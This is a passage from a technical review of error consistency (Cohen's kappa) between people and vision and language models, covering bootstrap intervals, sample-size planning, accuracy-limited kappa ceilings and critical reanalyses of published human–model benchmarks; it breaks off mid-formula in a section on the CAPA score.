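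A significance test can detect dependence even when the estimate of κ is imprecise. Suppose again that two systems each make 8 errors on 160 items. If the errors were independent, the systems would share three or more only 0.4% of the time, so three shared errors are strong evidence of dependence, even though the resulting estimate of 0.34 is very imprecise. Two or more shared errors would occur by chance 5.3% of the time, which narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. If the true κ is 0.3, only about half of such test sets contain three or more shared errors.

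At this accuracy the test has almost no power to detect systems that avoid each other's errors. Two thirds of independent pairs with 8 errors per system have no errors in common, so finding no shared errors is not evidence of avoidance. A significant positive result rules out independence, but shared item difficulty could still explain it.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items as the same people, their κ values tend to rise and fall together. A sample that happens to include many images on which people and machines both fail will raise both scores. Separate intervals ignore this, so two of them can overlap even when the data clearly favor one model. A paired bootstrap works on the difference directly:

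1. Keep three results for each item: the person's, the first model's and the second model's.
2. Draw items with replacement, using the same draw for both models.
3. Compute each model's κ with the person and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat, and take the central 95% of the differences.

If that interval excludes zero, there are enough items to distinguish the two models. McKenzie and colleagues developed a resampling method for comparing correlated kappas in 1996, and Vanbelle and Albert published a bootstrap method in 2008.

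A paired interval can detect a difference between two κ values even when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose a person and two models are each 50% accurate on 400 items. One model has a κ of 0.4 with the person, the other has 0.3, and the models have a κ of 0.7 with each other. The separate intervals overlap, running from about 0.31 to 0.49 and from 0.21 to 0.39, but the paired interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.18 and excludes zero. Pairing helps more when the two models are more alike. Klein and colleagues check for overlap between separate intervals when they reassess published rankings, which is therefore a stricter standard than testing the difference.

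Someone who compares many pairs of models still has to allow for the number of comparisons, because one in twenty will look significant by chance at the 5% level.

### When people or models are also a sample

Resampling items estimates only how much κ would change if the same people and model saw different items, but most researchers want to draw conclusions about people in general. Athreya and Malladi compared models with ten observers on 80 silhouettes. They resampled the silhouettes 1,000 times but not the observers, so their intervals do not account for the possibility that ten other people would have made different mistakes.

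Geirhos and colleagues calculated their intervals for group averages from the standard error of the mean across comparisons. With a single model, these intervals reflect differences between people but not the variation from sampling items, because every person is compared with the same model on the same items. For comparisons among people, ten observers make 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each observer appears in nine of them.

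A bootstrap can redraw both:

1. Draw as many people as took part, with replacement.
2. Draw n items with replacement, and use the same items for everyone drawn.
3. Compute κ between the model and each drawn person, and average.
4. For the human-to-human ceiling, average κ over the drawn pairs, but leave out any pair made up of the same person drawn twice.
5. Repeat, and take percentiles as before.

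The exclusion in step 4 matters because people agree perfectly with themselves. With ten people, one drawn pair in ten would, on average, be the same person twice. If the true ceiling were 0.40, including these pairs would raise the estimate to about 0.46.

Gwet handles the same problem with a formula that adds two terms. The first is the variance from sampling items. The second comes from leaving out each of the r raters in turn, summing the squared changes in the coefficient, and multiplying the sum by (r − 1)/r. Neither method helps much with very few people, because four observers provide little information about how much people in general vary, even if they are resampled many times.

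A claim about language models or vision models as a group requires resampling the models too. Closely related models, such as different sizes of one model, are not independent draws, so resampling whole families is safer.

### Planning a study

Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per system as a rule of thumb, a compromise between the interval widths in their simulations and what is practical with human participants. They also advise aiming for an accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%. With 1,000 trials and a κ of 0.5, the margin is about ±0.06 at 75% accuracy and ±0.09 at 90%. These margins are narrow enough to distinguish a model at 0.2 from a ceiling of 0.4, but not to rank models whose scores differ by 0.02.

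A researcher who knows the precision needed can calculate the sample size, which is better than using a rule of thumb. In Cantor's method, the researcher looks up Q for the expected accuracies and κ, then divides it by the square of the desired standard error. If κ is about 0.4, a margin of ±0.05 requires about 1,700 items at 75% accuracy and about 3,400 at 90%.

Cantor gives a similar formula for tests. If both raters use each label half the time, a study needs 131 items to have an 80% chance of showing that κ exceeds 0.3 when it is really 0.5, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. For two systems, the formula gives about 330 items at 90% accuracy and 610 at 95%. When expected accuracies are very high or the design is complicated, simulating the planned study is more reliable than either formula.

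AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* argues that sample size planning can fail altogether. However many subjects a study has, some pattern of ratings by two raters gives kappa a standard error above 0.3. Gwet likewise found a pattern with a standard error of 0.32 for 100 subjects. The arithmetic is sound. If two systems each fail twice and share one failure, the standard error is about 0.31 whether they answered 100 items or 10,000. But in this example accuracy has to rise from 98% to 99.98% as the test grows. If accuracy stays the same, more items bring more failures and the standard error falls as usual. A pilot study that estimates accuracy is usually enough to rule out the worst case.

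The recommended numbers are often out of reach because participants tire, specialists' time is expensive, and many benchmarks have a fixed set of a few hundred questions. The edge-image experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analyzed had 160 trials per observer, and Athreya and Malladi had 80 silhouettes. Adding observers makes the human side of such a comparison more precise, but a model that is 90% accurate on 80 images still makes only eight errors.

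Experimenters also cannot always adjust accuracy. A strong model may be right on 98% of the items in any test that people can do, and when many models are compared, they cannot all have 75% accuracy. Experimenters can make images harder by blurring them or adding noise, but they are then measuring errors on degraded images, and those errors may have different causes from errors on ordinary images.

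Averaging κ over several small conditions reduces the random error but not the downward bias. If the conditions use different images, the random error shrinks by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of conditions. If each condition has so few errors that perfect records are common, the average will still be too low, and its narrow confidence interval will make it look reliable.

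## Experiments comparing human and model errors in vision

In most experiments on error consistency in vision, people and models sort the same images into 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. The experimenters distort most of the images, because people and models make too few mistakes on clean photographs to compare.

### Sixteen networks and ten observers

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier in 2020, with ten people who saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 fine-grained classes. To convert a network's output into one of the 16 everyday categories, the researchers averaged its probabilities over the fine-grained classes in each category, such as all the dog breeds.

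The main experiment used 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Of two smaller experiments, one used 160 line drawings and the other used 160 black silhouettes. On the cue-conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network.

CORnet-S did no better. Its κ with people was 0.066, although its developers had designed it to resemble the brain's visual system. They had called it the best current model of that system, partly because it predicted the firing of neurons well. It was far more consistent with ResNet-50 (0.711), and AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, was slightly more consistent with people (0.080). Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and the networks were very likely using different strategies.

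The gap between people and networks looks smaller once accuracy is taken into account. Answers to cue-conflict images counted as correct only if they named the shape, and networks mostly classified by texture. The last column of this table follows from the accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues report.

| Images | Average human accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy | Highest possible κ between them |
|---|---|---|---|
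| Cue conflict | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

ResNet-50's 0.068 is therefore more than half of the highest value it could have reached. Pairs of people differed much less in accuracy, so their maximum was about 0.77 on average, and their 0.331 is less than half of that. People were right on roughly 90% of the images that ResNet-50 got right and on 75% of those it got wrong.

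This does not make ResNet-50 human-like. A 60-point gap in accuracy is a large difference in behavior, but it was visible without κ. On the line drawings, κ was practically guaranteed to be close to zero. The comparison between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 is much stronger evidence, because each model classified 18% of the cue-conflict images correctly, so their κ could have been anything up to 1.

κ had the most room to vary on silhouettes. They were also the only one of the three altered image sets on which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more consistent with people. On unaltered photographs, which had only two observers, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less consistent with people.

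### More training data

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), from the same laboratory, published a much larger benchmark in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, rotated images and images with added noise. Ninety observers completed 85,120 trials. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short further processing in the brain.

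They computed κ separately for each observer and each strength of distortion, then averaged the results. Pooling the strengths would inflate κ, because people and models both do worse on heavily distorted images. Suppose a person and a model are both right on 90% of mildly distorted images and 30% of severely distorted ones, and their errors are independent within each group. κ is 0 in each group, but pooling equal numbers of images from the two raises it to 0.38.

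The best models were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets, but their κ with people was well below the κ between people. The gap was smaller for several models trained on much more data than the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and smallest for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. More data did not always raise κ. Noisy Student was trained on 300 million images and was much more accurate than people, but its κ with them was low.

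The relationship between accuracy and κ also depended on the type of image. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ with people. On the other twelve, the models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models did not have higher κ.

The upper limit on κ would push the results in this direction even if models became no more human-like. As a model's accuracy improves, this limit rises if the model is less accurate than people and falls if it is already more accurate. The averages alone are not enough to determine how much of the pattern this explains. Klein and colleagues later calculated confidence intervals for the 2021 scores, which help in judging how far the ranking of individual models can be trusted.

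The models also made very similar errors to each other, largely regardless of architecture. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that models trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts. If so, two copies of one architecture trained on different images should agree less than two different architectures trained on the same images, and the researchers found evidence of this.

### People with more time

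*LAION-C* followed in 2025, with distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on images from across the web. For example, it covers photographs with stickers or geometric shapes, or rebuilds them as mosaics of other photographs. Nineteen people classified 600 images each (11,400 trials) and could look at each image for 2.5 seconds instead of 200 milliseconds.

The best of the 58 models was right on 67.5% of images, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best person. κ between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the figure caption, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text. The researchers inferred that the models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

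That conclusion is hard to check with κ alone. Only one person saw each image, so κ between two people can't be calculated, and a model's κ of 0.4 could be close to that value or far below it. The researchers also describe comparing each model with a single list of human responses. If that list mixes mild and severe distortions, part of the κ comes from differences in distortion strength, as in the pooled example above.

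A mismatch in accuracy has the opposite effect, lowering the maximum possible κ. On images with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, the best model overall was right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%, so their κ could not have exceeded about 0.06.

The sticker images provide better evidence of a difference in strategy. At the highest intensity, stickers hid about 92% of the object, yet some models could still classify the image. The researchers think these models used the visible parts of the background.

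### The same wrong category

Error consistency does not take into account which wrong category an observer chooses, so *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other measures.

**Misclassification agreement** is Cohen's κ for the categories two observers chose on the images they both got wrong. Suppose a person and a model both fail on 50 images and choose the same wrong category for 20 of them, when 5 matches would be expected by chance from how often each chose each category. The score is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.33.

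**Class-level error divergence** compares, for each true category, how two observers' mistakes are distributed over the wrong categories. The observers don't need to see the same images. The measure uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. It then averages the results over categories, giving more weight to those that produced more errors. Two observers who often mistake cats for dogs will have a low divergence even if they misclassify different cats, though their error consistency may then be zero.

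Xu and colleagues applied these measures to 31 models and 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021. A blur setting can't be compared directly with a noise setting, so they placed all the conditions on one scale by how much each lowered human accuracy relative to undistorted images. They then used a statistical clustering method to divide the scale into four ranges: reference, near, far and extreme. They left the extreme range out when ranking models because people were guessing in it.

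The measures gave different results for several kinds of distortion. When contrast was very low, people agreed closely on which images they could recognize, but when two people misclassified the same image, they seldom chose the same wrong category. For one of the "eidolon" distortions, which scramble an image's local structure, error consistency in the near range was fairly low but misclassification agreement was exceptionally high. Moderate noise and moderate blur gave similar error consistency between people, but noise gave much higher misclassification agreement.

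Xu and colleagues suggest that some damaged images contain a "false lead" that draws different observers to the same wrong answer. An image that is merely too faint contains no such lead, which would fit the low-contrast results.

One study also used class-level error divergence to compare people's mistakes across conditions. Conditions of similar difficulty produced more similar mistakes than conditions with the same type of distortion. For instance, the error patterns for mild and severe blur can differ more than those for mild blur and mild noise. Error consistency could not have revealed this, because it needs paired responses to each image.

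Xu and colleagues ranked models by averaging error consistency and misclassification agreement, then dividing by the same score for pairs of people. Models trained on images and text together ranked highest overall. Convolutional networks were more human-like than the newer vision transformers in the near range but less human-like in the far range. No model came close to the score for pairs of people.

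However, sorting conditions by human accuracy does not equalize the models' accuracy. Convolutional networks performed poorly on blurred images, and in the far range their error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Their low accuracy alone would explain some of that drop.

### Whether accuracy leaves κ free

Athreya and Malladi reused the silhouettes and the ten observers from the 2020 analysis. They tested 45 models on 80 of the 160 images and used the other 80 to train a simple readout for models that can't answer in words. The average person was right on 71.9% of the 80 test images, and the human-to-human ceiling for κ was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of them had a κ at or above the ceiling.

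GPT-5.4 Pro only just qualifies as one of the four, with a score of 0.493. Athreya and Malladi calculated that score without the six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, 0.589, and its confidence interval included the ceiling.

Athreya and Malladi conclude that accuracy and human-likeness are different properties, and that the gap between them is not a measurement artifact. They reason that accuracy fixes only the average of a model's correctness vector, while κ is a covariance "that accuracy leaves free" and depends on which items the model gets right.

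This is wrong as a general statement, because unequal accuracies limit κ. A model with 95% accuracy could not have a κ above about 0.24 with observers at 72%, even if the observers also got wrong every image it got wrong. Its κ would be far below the ceiling of 0.489 whatever strategy it used.

However, none of the 45 models was that accurate. The highest accuracy was 85.1%, which allows a κ of up to 0.62. The next table gives the maximum κ for several models, based on each model's accuracy and the average human accuracy. The maximums for pairs of people are rougher because they are based on individual accuracies on all 160 silhouettes.

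| | Accuracy | κ with people | Highest possible κ | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people, average | 71.9% | 0.49 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| MAE | 38.8% | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
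| BEiT | 36.2% | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

GPT-5.5 and ViT-B/16 have the same accuracy, but one has more than twice the κ of the other. So between about 72% and 85% accuracy, κ can vary considerably among models with similar accuracy, and Athreya and Malladi are right about most of their models.

The 30 models that were more accurate than people but fell below the ceiling had a median κ equal to 78% of the ceiling. Differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be. To adjust for this, one can divide each model's κ by its maximum possible value, and the ceiling by the average maximum for pairs of people. The median then rises only to roughly 80%, because the ten observers also differed in accuracy, from 59% to 84%, which limits κ between people about as much as it limits κ between people and a model with 80% accuracy. Adjusting only the models' scores would make the gap seem to disappear.

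The adjustment matters more at the extremes. Athreya and Malladi single out SigLIP, among other models, for exceeding human accuracy while sharing little of the human error pattern. Its κ is 75% of the ceiling before the adjustment and around 90% after it. BEiT and MAE, two models trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had the lowest κ of the 15 image encoders, which Athreya and Malladi link to the training method. Both were right on fewer than 40% of the silhouettes, so their κ could not have exceeded 0.40. When κ is measured as a share of its maximum, both models rank above ViT-B/16 and close to the typical model.

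### Response options and random errors

The number of response options affects κ because people and models sometimes guess correctly. Suppose two observers recognize the same 60% of images and guess on the rest. With 16 options, they rarely guess right, and κ is 0.90. With two options, they guess right half the time, often on different images, and κ drops to 0.38.

A low κ on a two-option task is weak evidence that a model and people perceive differently, especially if either makes few errors. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports κ values of 0.01 and 0.08 between a model and two groups of people who judged whether two objects were the same. The model was right 96% of the time, so there were few errors to compare.

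Random errors also lower the human-to-human ceiling, so a model can exceed it. Suppose people all find the same half of the images hard, but each person's result is reversed at random on 10% of images. κ between two people is then 0.64. A model that follows the shared pattern without random errors would have a κ of 0.80 with each of them. The higher κ would mean only that the model is less erratic than a person, not that it is more human.

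Athreya and Malladi considered whether their method made the ceiling easier for models to reach, because they compared each model with the average results of all ten observers, while the ceiling is an average over pairs of individuals. When they compared each person with the average results of the other nine, the mean was 0.487, almost identical to the ceiling. That shows the two calculations are compatible, but because each person still made random errors, it doesn't show how high a model without such errors could score.

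Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated that limit for the 2021 benchmark. The average κ between people was 0.43, but the best possible set of right and wrong results, with an accuracy of 67%, would reach 0.674. Despite its name, the human-to-human ceiling is therefore a reference level, and a model above it may still be able to improve.

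Models can also be inconsistent between runs. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models three times each on following paths in 300 images. κ between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of colors 42% to 74% of the time, which would almost never happen by chance. The errors were mostly systematic, but a single run of the least stable model would understate how closely its typical behavior matches people's.

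Researchers can also deal with random errors by averaging them out. They split the human responses and the model's responses each into two halves and correlate the average results for each item. They then divide the human–model correlation by the square root of the product of the two split-half correlations. In *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), the human–model correlation before this division was much more closely related across models to κ (r = 0.94) than to accuracy (r = 0.48). The two methods would therefore have ranked the models in much the same way, at least in that study.

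### Viewing time and mechanism

High error consistency does not explain why the same images are hard for both people and a model, as the history of one high score on the 2021 benchmark illustrates.

The high κ between people and the image generator Imagen is not good evidence that learning to generate images makes a model's vision more human-like. When researchers used Imagen as a classifier in 2023, it reached a κ of 0.31 with people, the highest value until then. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen first shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They did the same to the images for an ordinary CLIP-type classifier, which had no generative training, and its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the images instead raised it to 0.37.

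Wolff and colleagues attribute the effect to viewing time. At 200 milliseconds, people are much less sensitive to fine detail than to coarse shapes, so a blurred image is closer to what the observers could use. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity at that duration gave a κ of 0.365, about as high as the best blur gave.

Blurring also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average, but matching human accuracy does not by itself explain the increase in κ. If the classifier had lost the same six points through mistakes on random images, its κ would have fallen to about 0.24, judging by the average accuracies. The additional mistakes must have been mostly on images that people also found hard.

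The result might not hold when people view images for longer. They then see more detail, move their eyes around the image and make fewer mistakes. A larger share of those mistakes comes from lapses of attention, which no model could predict. κ values from the 200-millisecond experiments are therefore not directly comparable with those from *LAION-C*, where people had 2.5 seconds.

A low κ can be more informative about mechanism than a high one if the accuracies are similar and people agree well with each other. ViT-B/16 is only four points more accurate than people on silhouettes, but its κ of 0.22 is less than half the ceiling, so it probably recognizes silhouettes differently than people do.

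## Re-analyses of published human–model comparisons

Klein and colleagues recalculated the results of two influential benchmarks and added confidence intervals. Model-vs-human, from 2021, covers 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. Brain-Score is a public leaderboard that ranks neural networks by how closely they resemble the brain and its behavior. The gap between people and models held up, but most differences between models ranked next to each other did not.

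### The 2021 benchmark

A model's published score on the 2021 benchmark is an average of averages:

1. In each condition, meaning one strength of one distortion, compute κ between the model and each observer, and average over the observers.
2. Average over the conditions of each distortion.
3. Average over the 17 distortions.

Most conditions had four to six observers, and each condition had 160 to 640 images. Klein and colleagues resampled the trials with replacement and repeated all three steps 10,000 times, so their intervals apply to the final score. Averaging makes that score fairly stable, but scores for a single distortion, such as phase scrambling, had much wider intervals.

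People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models. Brendel and Wichmann, two of the benchmark's senior authors, took part in the re-analysis, and Geirhos supplied the raw data.

The bootstrap accounts only for the sampling of trials, not for the fact that people's accuracies are closer to each other's than to the models'. Klein and colleagues note that this would raise κ between people anyway. Although the blurred classifier of Wolff and colleagues was exactly as accurate overall as the average person, its κ with people was still 0.06 below the κ between people. That is less than half the gap for the same classifier without blurring.

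The ranking of models was less certain, since each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbors. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with each resampled one using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. The average τ was 0.88.

They mistakenly interpret 0.88 as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order. It is the difference between the share of pairs that keep their order (94%) and the share that switch (6%), so the ranking is more stable than their wording suggests. Fifty-two models form 1,326 pairs, of which about 80 switch in a typical resample. Only 51 of the pairs are direct neighbors, so the benchmark can distinguish most models that are far apart in the ranking, but not those next to each other.

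A new set of images would probably change the order more than this. The original ranking also has sampling error, so two independent experiments could disagree on up to about twice as many pairs.

### Brain-Score

Brain-Score uses the same human data but divides a model's κ in each condition by the κ between people. Klein and colleagues first multiplied the scores by the κ between people to recover the original values. They could not resample the trials, because nobody had stored the models' answers to individual images and some of the models weren't publicly available.

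Instead, they simulated the missing answers with their copy model, which requires κ, the human accuracy and the tested model's accuracy in each condition. They had the first two, and for the third they used the middle of the range of possible values. For example, if people are right on 75% of images and κ is 0.20, the model's accuracy must be between 25% and 96%, because that κ would be impossible if the two accuracies differed more.

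The best model was again a version of CLIP. The intervals for the others were so wide that any of the top ten could have been second.

Klein and colleagues call these intervals conservative, but they simulated a separate set of model answers for each observer, which makes the intervals too narrow. A real model gives one set of answers, which is compared with every observer, so its sampling errors average out less. On the other hand, judging models by whether their intervals overlap is too strict. All the models saw the same images, so a paired comparison might have separated some whose intervals overlap. "Any of the top ten" is therefore a rough estimate.

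The images also differ. Wolff and colleagues point out that Brain-Score surrounds each image with gray to standardize its apparent size, which effectively shrinks the image. As a result, Brain-Score's κ values don't match those from the original benchmark. Shrinking can raise κ, so a model could rank differently on the two leaderboards even if the human data are the same.

### Rankings without intervals

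Other studies have published κ values without intervals. Klein and colleagues' examples include *LAION-C*, which Klein and Brendel co-authored.

A benchmark can fix this by bootstrapping the whole score, reporting how stable the ranking is, and testing differences between models on the same images. This takes little computing but requires keeping every model's answer to every image. The benchmark may also have to replace its list of ranks with a few large groups of statistically indistinguishable models. That is a drawback for a leaderboard, though perhaps not for the 2021 benchmark, whose stated main purpose was "to generate insights, not winners".

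A model's κ can be estimated precisely and still be low mainly because of the model's accuracy, so confidence intervals do not solve problems with what the score measures.

### Mismatched accuracies

Klein and colleagues plotted the accuracies of every model and observer in the 2021 data and found many conditions in which model and observer accuracies differed so much that κ could only be very small. In those conditions, a low κ provides little information about which images the model gets wrong.

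Klein and colleagues reject leaving out those conditions because the mismatch depends on the model. Each model would be scored on its own set of conditions, so the scores would no longer be comparable. Using only conditions with no mismatch for any model would keep the scores comparable, but there may be very few of them. In *LAION-C*, the best models were about as accurate as people on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images, but older networks did much worse on these distortions.

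Experimenters can instead adjust the difficulty of the images until a particular model and people have similar accuracies. This requires new human data, and people and the model may then need different images, in which case κ can't be computed. The easiest option is to publish the maximum possible κ beside each score. This prevents misreadings but can't recover information the experimenters didn't collect.

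*HumanVQA* (2026), a study of questions about images, compares each model with 100 simulated responders that have the same accuracy but make errors at random, then reports a disagreement ratio. With enough simulated responders, this ratio approaches 1 − κ, so it has the same limitations as κ.

Raw overlap is worse because it rewards accuracy directly. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2021 that raw overlap is not a good measure on its own, yet their overall ranking averages each model's ranks on raw overlap, κ and the difference in accuracy. A model could therefore move up the ranking by becoming more accurate, with no change in how well its errors match people's beyond chance. In their own results, models trained on large datasets came close to people on raw overlap but not on κ.

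Leaving raw overlap out of the ranking would cost little, but it would give more weight to κ, which is the noisier measure.

### Low scores for very accurate models

The problem is worst when a model makes almost no errors. If people are 72% accurate, the kappa between them and a 99% accurate model cannot exceed about 0.05.

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that the amount of training data explained why CLIP's errors were unusually similar to people's, because Noisy Student had almost as much data and a low κ. But Noisy Student was also far more accurate than people, which lowers the κ it could reach, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the data explanation than it appears. They report Noisy Student's high accuracy, but their only caveat about the comparison is that the two models were trained on labels of different quality.

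Wolff and colleagues argue that a model with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't, so its behavior should diverge from theirs. That may often be true, but a low κ can't confirm it, because a model that used the same features with less internal noise would also be more accurate than people and have a low κ.

Looking directly at the model's few errors is more informative. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 1,000 images, and a person fails on 280, including 8 of those 10. κ is only 0.04, but the person fails on 80% of the images the model gets wrong, compared with 28% overall. If the errors were unrelated, an overlap this large would occur about once in a thousand tests. The 80% estimate is imprecise, however, because with only ten errors its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Harder images would produce more errors, but they would test the model on something else.

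### Averages over unlike conditions

A model can match people's average accuracy and still have a low maximum κ in each condition. In this example, people are right on 80% of mildly distorted images and 40% of severely distorted ones. Both models are right on 60% overall, and each reaches half of its maximum κ in both conditions.

| | Accuracy, mild | Highest κ, mild | Accuracy, severe | Highest κ, severe | Average κ |
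|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 1 | 40% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 95% | 0.35 | 25% | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Model A's score is twice as high because distortion affects its accuracy the same way it affects people's. This similarity is real, but a reader who saw only the averages would probably conclude that the models differ in *which* images they get wrong.

The 2021 benchmark averages over conditions in this way. It also gives every distortion equal weight, so each level of a four-level distortion counts a quarter as much as the whole set of sketches. Klein and colleagues ranked the models separately for each of the 17 distortions and found that some pairs of rankings were highly correlated and others were not, differences that are not visible in the overall ranking.

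Conditions that are too hard for people also distort the comparison. Xu and colleagues examined 65 conditions from the same data and found that people were not significantly better than guessing in 11 of them. When people can only guess, κ will be near 0 for any model. The 2021 benchmark excludes a few conditions with very low human accuracy from its official score.

Xu and colleagues group the remaining conditions by difficulty, which reveals changes in the ranking that an overall average hides. But each score is less precise because it rests on fewer trials. Grouping also produces several rankings instead of one, and a researcher could choose the most flattering.

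### Dividing by a noisy ceiling

Both Brain-Score and Xu and colleagues divide a model's score in each condition by the score for pairs of people. This is sensible in principle, because a model shouldn't be expected to agree with people when they don't agree with each other. But the divisor is an estimate, often from very few people. Xu and colleagues had four participants per condition, who form only six pairs. Agreement can also vary widely between pairs, with κ ranging from 0.150 to 0.812 among the ten observers in Athreya and Malladi's silhouette study.

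Noise in the measured ceiling also inflates the average ratio, because the ceiling is the divisor. Suppose a model's κ is 0.10 and the true ceiling is 0.20, so the ratio should be 0.5. If half of all experiments measured a ceiling of 0.10 and the other half 0.30, the ratios would be 1 and 0.33, averaging 0.67.

Dividing κ by the ceiling doesn't change the ranking of models within one condition, because every model has the same divisor. But averaging these ratios across conditions gives the most weight to conditions with low ceilings. An increase of 0.05 in κ adds 0.1 to the ratio if the ceiling is 0.5, but 0.5 if the ceiling is 0.1. Conditions in which people barely agree can therefore determine the overall ranking.

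It is safer to average the model's κ and the ceiling separately, divide once at the end, and bootstrap the whole calculation. But the result no longer adjusts for human agreement in each condition, which was the reason for dividing. Reporting the two numbers side by side avoids the problem. Testing more people would help most, but it is expensive in a laboratory, and Geirhos and colleagues decided against recruiting online because they wanted precise timing, calibrated screens and a fixed viewing distance.

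Wolff and colleagues replaced the human ceiling with the highest average κ that a model could have with the observers at each accuracy. They calculated this maximum separately for every possible number of correct answers. Once that number is fixed, the average κ is a sum of separate contributions from each image, so it is highest when the model is right on the images with the largest contributions. These are mostly images that many observers got right.

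This method produced the maximum of 0.674 for the 2021 benchmark. It accounts for the observers' actual accuracies, but it also fits their lapses of attention. Because each condition had only a few observers, some of the 0.674 comes from matching random mistakes that no model could predict, so the realistic limit is lower.

### Pooling observers before comparing

Some studies combine people's answers into a majority vote before computing κ. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* with 1,200 short videos from Physion, a benchmark in which people and models predict whether two objects will touch. About 100 people judged each video. The best model, V-JEPA2, was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% for people.

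To measure agreement among people, Li and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two halves, took a majority vote in each, and computed κ between the votes. This κ averaged 0.91. The κ between the majority vote of the model's eight training runs and that of all the people was only 0.48. They concluded that the model reaches human accuracy with a non-human strategy.

The 0.91 measures how reliable a vote of about 50 people is, not how well two people agree. A large enough vote will be reliable even if individuals often disagree. Suppose the more popular answer is "yes" for half the videos and "no" for the other half, and each person independently gives the popular answer 70% of the time. Then κ is 0.16 between two people but about 0.99 between two votes of 50.

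The comparison shows that the model differs systematically from the majority of people, because both votes are too reliable for noise to explain a κ of 0.48. But an individual might also have a κ of about 0.5 with the majority, so the comparison doesn't show that the model differs from people more than they differ from each other. Pooling the model's eight runs doesn't make the comparison fair, because they use the same underlying network and differ only in a small part trained on top of it.

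These values also compare answers, not correctness. If each vote was right on about three quarters of the videos, error consistency would be roughly 0.3 between the model and people and 0.87 between the two halves.

Li and colleagues also divided the number of videos that two systems both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. This ratio averaged 0.41 between models and 0.26 between models and people, and they describe models as sharing errors with each other "but not with humans". The ratio is not corrected for chance. Judging by the reported accuracies and rates of agreement, unrelated errors would give about 0.18 between models and 0.15 between models and people. Models therefore share more errors with people than chance would produce, although fewer than they share with each other.

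The usual fix is to compute κ with each person separately and then average, for both models and people. This requires individual responses, and each κ is noisier because it includes people's random errors. Researchers who need a consensus can compare each person with the consensus of the others. *HumanVQA* used this approach in evaluating 20 models. The best models reached a κ of about 0.4 with the consensus, while individual people reached 0.63 and 0.51 in the two conditions without a time limit. When people saw the images only briefly, they reached 0.37 and 0.39. A score of 0.4 would therefore be well below the human level without a time limit, but about equal to it with brief viewing.

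## Observational studies of errors shared by language models

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives, so it loses a lot of information on multiple-choice tests. If two language models fail the same 400 ten-option questions and pick at random among the wrong options, they give the same answer to only about 44, but error consistency counts them as agreeing on all 400.

Several groups of researchers have therefore measured shared answers instead of shared failures. Their studies are mostly observational, comparing models that companies and hobbyists had already released. From such comparisons, researchers can find out which models err alike, but finding out why is much harder. The measures differ in which questions they count and how they define chance, and these differences affect the best-known finding in the field, that better models make more similar mistakes.

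### CAPA and confidence

The CAPA score of Goel and colleagues uses the probabilities that two models assign to each option. If P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o, then

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ P₁(o)P₂(o).

This is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. For the chance term, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probability each model gives to the right option, and k the number of options:

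expected agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1).

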